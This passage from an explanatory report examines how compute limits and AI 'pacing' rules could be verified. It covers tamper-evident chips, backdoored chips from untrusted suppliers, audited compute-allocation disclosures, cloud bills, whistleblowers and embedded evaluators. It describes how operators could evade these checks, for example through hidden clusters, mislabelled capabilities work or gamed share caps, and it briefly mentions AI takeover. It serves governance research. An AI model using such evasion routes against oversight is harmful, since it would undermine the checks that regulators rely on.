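Independent sensors help because their evidence does not depend on the stolen key. If a chip's reports show that it was idle for a month but the electricity meter shows heavy use, something is wrong. The traffic hashes that Cankaya and colleagues propose would provide another check of this kind.

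Sensors cannot fully replace a lost record. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much hidden work a power meter could reveal. The verifier can rerun the declared work on its own hardware to measure how much energy each operation takes. It cannot do this for hidden work, because the operator chooses the number format, the values to multiply and how far the data moves, and the meter does not reveal those choices. The same amount of unexplained energy could therefore represent different amounts of computation.

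### Chips from an untrusted supplier

All these defences assume the chip was uncompromised when it left the factory. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each side might have to rely on chips that the other side's companies had designed or made. A chip with a built-in back door would still have a genuine key and an intact seal.

Baker and colleagues' main answer is to check the design and then check that the chips match it. The supplier would disclose the relevant part of the design, either publicly or under an arrangement that protected its trade secrets. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, remove their layers one at a time, and scan each layer with an electron microscope. This process destroys the sampled chips. It could also be slow, because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but different teams could work on different layers using separate copies of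 the chip.

A perfect match would show only that the factory followed the design, which could contain a back door. Experts would therefore have to try to break the design and, for small parts, prove mathematically that they behave correctly. This is much easier for a small security module than for a whole GPU. Smaller programs are also easier to check. Linux has millions of lines of code, but some programs that isolate virtual machines have only tens of thousands.

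The verifier also needs the correct firmware hashes, which normally come from the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could instead simulate an approved startup together on protected hardware and record the hashes it produces.

A supplier might also understate a chip's speed. If a chip could do twice as many FLOP per cycle as its supplier stated, the upper limit calculated from its cycle counter would be half the true limit. Inspectors could test the chip against known ones or work out its maximum speed from the scans.

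If the chips remain untrustworthy, Baker and colleagues would rely on separate monitoring devices, which the verifier could buy from suppliers it trusts. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result. Then one dishonest processor could not change the result, though it might still sabotage the chip.

Much of this is expensive and difficult, and Baker and colleagues present the hardest steps as options for strong assurance. They also note that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design information for leading AI chips, so disclosing it could be less harmful than it first appears.

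### Whether tamper evidence is enough against a state

Ansari argues that hardware that supports compute rules does not have to be tamper-proof and should instead follow the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for evidence of interference with nuclear materials and equipment. On this view, cheating should cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance, and an attack by a state should leave traces that someone can find later.

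The argument depends on the number of chips. A state laboratory could probably alter one chip, but altering thousands individually would be far too expensive. Imperfect seals could also be good enough at that scale. Suppose an operator alters 800 of 10,000 chips, about as many as a year-long run of 10^25 FLOP would need. If inspectors examined 50 chips at random and overlooked half of the broken seals, they would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one broken seal.

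Ansari's standard does not cover every case. As argued earlier, tamper evidence cannot stop a state from openly breaking a limit. It also cannot reveal a back door that was there from the start, because nobody has tampered with the chip since. Ansari considers this kind of supply-chain attack the more serious threat from states, since one change at the factory can affect an entire production run. The standard therefore needs the design checks that Baker and colleagues describe.

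Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably compromise the best sealed enclosures available today, but cannot estimate the cost per device. A state might also help design an enclosure and leave a weakness that only its own specialists know about. O'Gara and colleagues add that some tools for attacking chips are becoming cheaper, and that chips are becoming more complex, which makes hidden changes harder to find.

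The usual reply is to add redundant checks. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A state that broke the chips' security would still have to mislead the sensors and keep its employees silent.

The benefit of combining layers depends on how independent they are. If each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, independently of the others, all six would miss it about 1.6% of the time. If one weakness defeated all three technical layers at once, they would count as a single layer, and the chance of a miss would rise to about 6%. The layers also have to cover every way of cheating, including hidden data centres.

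Not all six layers are ready. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new hardware, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

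## Can audited company records do the job before new hardware arrives?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips from frontier AI development, counting from when a chipmaker begins active work. That includes roughly one to four years for chip companies to add the hardware to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older generation is no longer useful for frontier work. If work began in January 2027, the changeover would come between September 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a slower estimate of 5.5 to 8 years in all, which would put it between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

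These dates assume that companies keep buying new chips at the recent rate. If growth slowed, the old chips would matter for longer.

A separate device that fits existing servers could arrive sooner. Petrie and Aarne note that each tray in NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack has eight drive slots, some of which may be free. A firmware update would be faster still, but its protection would be only as good as the chip's existing security features. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030, because developers may still be using those buildings and chips after 2030.

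### What the 2026 pacing proposals would need

In 2026 many people in the AI industry began to call for "pacing", or deliberately controlling how fast AI capabilities advance. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would need. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorses the request and notes that it is for preparation, not for a slowdown now. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no company can risk slowing down alone. A company that slows down therefore needs evidence that its competitors are doing the same.

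Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability gains in September. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the whole frontier. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

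Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time. The law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

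The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*, has published more detailed rules. In August, its *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers, or do AI research only with models at least nine months old. In November the group proposed capping the share of computing that goes to capabilities research.

Each of these measures would need different evidence:

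| Measure | What a verifier would have to establish |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait | When training ended, and that no capabilities research used the model in the next 14 days |
| Six-week delay | That no pretraining of the next model took place on any chip during those weeks |
| Nine-month rule | The age of every model that helped with AI research |
| 70% minimum for customers | The share of all computing that served outside customers |
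| Cap on capabilities research | The share of all computing that went to such research |

The five depend mainly on what each chip was doing and when, and on a complete list of the chips. None of them depends on a FLOP total for one model, which the legal thresholds require.

Delays to public release are much easier to verify. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Customers could see that the models were unavailable, but not whether Anthropic's own researchers were using them.

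### The proposed database and public report

The AI Futures Project proposes verified compute allocation disclosures, or VCAD. Companies would regularly report how they divide their computing between different uses, and an outside auditor would check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this could work.

The company first builds a database of every workload. Each entry gives the GPU-hours used, the type of chip and the time window. The other details depend on the type of work:

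| Workload | What else the log contains |
|---|---|
| Research and development | The owner, the code and datasets, the jobs it started, and any AI agent that started it |
| Serving customers | The account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the results feed into training |
| Internal use of models | The account, the model, the amount of text, whether the results feed into training, and any AI research jobs launched |
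| Monitoring | The owner, the model, the amount of text, and the workloads under watch |

The log also includes transcripts of models' inputs and outputs, except where the company has promised a customer not to retain data. An auditor could not read those customers' requests, so a company might try to hide research among them.

The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100-hours. The conversion rate can change the result. Suppose 10,000 older chips serve customers and 10,000 newer chips do research. Research takes 67% of the company's computing if a newer chip counts as two older ones, and 75% if it counts as three. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies publish their conversion rates.

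Next, AI classifiers and human staff decide which jobs count as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen define this as computing that has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. It includes training more capable models, experimenting on algorithms, and generating or filtering data. The company also estimates how much of its computing was idle, including spare machines and new racks not yet in use.

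The company would then publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen's illustration shows one company before and after it shifts computing away from capabilities research:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, with no use in training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with results used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
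| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second row counts as capabilities work, which gives totals of 66% before and 20% after.

Each report would also explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used. If a tenth of that computing were really capabilities work, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If the share were 2%, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise such a project as capabilities work from the company's description.

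In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the year to set up a more durable system. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any single detail.

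### What the auditor checks, and the 6% estimate

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's work into two parts. The auditor must confirm that the computing it can see matches the claimed allocation, and that the company has no computing hidden from it. A company can cheat on the first by mislabeling a job, and on the second by running the job on chips outside the log.

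Lifland shows why even a rule about a single model needs both. To verify that a company waits before using a model internally, the auditor has to check that no internal job runs the restricted model and that the company does not get the same help from outside, for example by having a customer use the released model for AI research and send back the results. The auditor also has to account for all the company's chips, because one hidden cluster could run the restricted model throughout the wait.

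For chips the auditor can see, the AI Futures Project's August proposal would give auditors the same access as privileged employees. They could check whether work labelled as serving customers really came from customers, and whether its results later turned up in training data. Companies would also agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, so the presence of any such data in training would itself be a violation. For hidden chips, the auditor would need the inventory and compute accounting described earlier.

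Dean and Larsen conclude that the basic version of their system is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They identify seven points of attack, most of them in the path from the chips through the logging software to the database. The two that worry them most, the use of outside computing and the mislabelling of capabilities work, can happen without anyone explicitly lying. A manager under a 15% cap might start to see more projects as safety research. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report state outright that the company did neither, which would make a later denial harder.

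They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. The system is still a proposal, and whether that error is small enough depends on the rule being checked. If the error is six percentage points of all computing, a company that reports 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%. That is 40% more than the cap allows, but still far below the 66% in the illustration, so the auditor could confirm that a large shift had taken place.

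The same 6% error is too large for checking compliance with a rule about one model. At a company with 100,000 H100s, it equals the work of 6,000 chips. At the effective speed in the 58-day example, those chips would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 48 days.

A cap on shares also does not limit the amount of computing. A company under a 15% cap could restore the amount that 66% represented in the illustration by making its fleet 4.4 times larger. Raising average utilisation from 25% to 40% would also yield 60% more FLOP from the same GPU-hours without changing the published percentages.

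### Cloud bills

Cloud bills could help an auditor look for computing missing from a developer's log. Suppose the bills cover 30 million chip-hours over two weeks, and the developer's own data centres could have supplied another 10 million. If the log accounts for 37 million chip-hours, including idle time, 3 million are missing. At the usual assumed speed, that is enough for 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Bills for rented chips already exist, and they come from another company, so the developer would need that company's help to falsify them. But they do not show what the chips did, and a contract for reserved chips produces the same bill whether the chips are busy or idle. For the developer's own machines, the auditor would need equipment records or electricity readings.

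Cloud companies can observe more about their customers' computing than their bills show. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist propose a way for these companies to detect developers who split or alter workloads to avoid regulation. Petrie and Aarne think cloud companies could serve as trusted intermediaries under domestic rules. They also think rival states might not agree on anyone to trust with such a detailed view of their AI programmes.

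Even domestically, the cloud companies are not fully independent of the developers. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) examined Anthropic's pre-IPO filing in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, and more than 40% of its revenue comes through their marketplaces. As of early November, the filing did not show how much Anthropic paid each of them, and Anthropic had not attached its computing contracts, so an outsider could not compare its bills with its chip use. Dean and Larsen want compute reports to become part of financial disclosures, where false statements would carry liability, but Anthropic's filing suggests that regulators would have to ask for the figures specifically.

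### Interviews, whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

Employees know things that bills don't show, such as why a team started a job and which model the job produced. The AI Futures Project's August proposal suggests that interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify a compute allocation if the government imposed harsh penalties for cheating, though the organization would still prefer auditors with internal access.

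Suppose each person who knows about a violation independently has a 5% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance of at least one report is then 79% if 30 people know and 23% if five do. People on one team may share a loyalty or fear, which would lower both figures. Dean and Larsen also warn of conspiracies that a company's own leaders do not know about, and interviews with executives would not reveal those.

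Interviews with employees may become weaker evidence as AI agents take over more of the work, because fewer employees will be able to say what a job was for. Agents already start some research jobs, which is why Dean and Larsen's log has a field for the agent that started a job.

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and that a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. An evaluator could pick an entry from the log, read the code and question its owner the same day, without waiting for someone to come forward. But an evaluator who sees only the systems the company provides could still miss a separate cluster.

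### What signed hardware reports would add

A company log contains much more about the purpose of a computation than a chip could record by itself. Its weakness is that the company runs the software that writes it. The different kinds of evidence compare as follows:

| Evidence | How much computing? | Which workload? | Which model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch-time attestation | No | No, unless the software can run only one workload | No, unless the software is tied to one model |
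| Audited company log | GPU-hours for each job | Code, data and owner | Listed for inference, but not for research jobs |
| Cloud bills | Chip-hours rented | No | No |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Rough scale | Yes, if the person knows the project | Yes, if the person knows the project |
| Periodic signed meter reports | A reading from each chip | No | No |
| Signed workload certificates | Can include it | Yes | Yes, through hashes of the weights |

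The gap in the log's last column matters for cumulative compute. Dean and Larsen's illustration includes a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours that lists the training program and dataset but no model. The log's pointers show which jobs started which others, but not which weights a run began from. A developer could therefore account for every GPU-hour, and the auditor still couldn't add up the compute used in the stages behind one model. Adding hashes of the starting and finished weights to each research entry would fix this without new hardware, provided the developer reported them honestly.

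Companies could also publish the total computing used to train each model. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that they already know these figures and could release them right away. An auditor could compare them with the log.

Signed meter reports would make it much harder to leave work out of the log. If a chip's meter showed a busy week and the log showed the chip as idle, the auditor would know that something was wrong without relying on the company's software. Workload certificates would also make it much harder to mislabel work, by tying the code and weights to the chip that ran them. People would still have to decide whether a project was safety research or capabilities research.

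Hardware matters most between rival states, since China would have little reason to trust an auditor working inside American companies. MIRI's near-term design for such cases would use network taps and repeated computation, and both sides could inspect its analogue parts. Until such tools are ready, David (in Somerville) expects a treaty would have to rely on inspectors and satellites.

### Objections to disclosure

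AI companies already publish many claims that outsiders cannot check. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 12 developers, using only the information released with them, and could directly verify 21%. VCAD would give an auditor the underlying records, but the public would still have to rely on the auditor's judgement.

That makes the auditor's independence important, because an auditor who depends on AI companies for money or computing may hesitate to accuse one. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. It also describes an inquiry by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The inquiry used $400,000 worth of AI output, on credits that OpenAI paid for.

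In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) accepts that limits on computing are easy to measure and agree on, but considers them fairly easy to game. Leicht also doubts that regular reports can keep up, and asks what might go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. Reports every two weeks would be a large improvement, but 100,000 chips running at the usual assumed speed could do 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP between reports. A 14-day wait could also begin and end within one reporting period. The published percentages would then not show it, and the auditor would have to search the database for that model and those days.

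The line between capabilities and safety research is another weak point. In its August proposal, the AI Futures Project said a regulator would find this line very difficult to draw, because the company knows more and most projects mix the two. The proposal would instead have required companies to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that labeled capabilities research as safety work would then be funding discoveries its competitors could use. But companies might keep their best models and methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them. Dean and Larsen's broad definition lets companies keep their results private, but it counts useful safety work against the cap if it also improves capabilities.

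### Disagreement about pacing itself

Some critics think the current offers are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait almost absurd and wants AI developers to stop. If dangerous capabilities were six model generations away, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, a 14-day wait for each generation would delay them by 84 days. Amodei describes the 14 days as a first small step and considers the six-week training delay substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

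elifland and romeo (2026) report in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that Evan Hubinger would rather block the internal use of new models than limit computing. They find compute caps about as good or slightly better, and the combination best, since a cap works immediately and a deployment lag has more effect later. Lifland replies that verifying a rule on internal use requires the same records as verifying a cap. That is largely right, although the auditor would need the identity and age of each model more than an exact division of GPU-hours.

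Lifland sees a further problem with delaying only the training runs. Researchers would keep improving their algorithms during the delay, so capabilities could jump when training resumed. A verifier who watched only for large training runs would miss those improvements, because researchers can develop them in many small experiments. A log of all workloads would include those experiments.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, is more reluctant to slow down, because advanced AI could bring economic growth and new cures for diseases. It wants governments to first specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, and to shift resources away from them only if companies cross a set threshold. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly argues that some preparation is worthwhile, even though it is unclear how much automated research will speed up AI or how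 dangerous it will be.

Building the records would fit that approach, because a company can keep a workload log without slowing anything down. Larsen and Dean argue that governments that later require pacing will be able to write the rules faster if companies have already built and tested the system.
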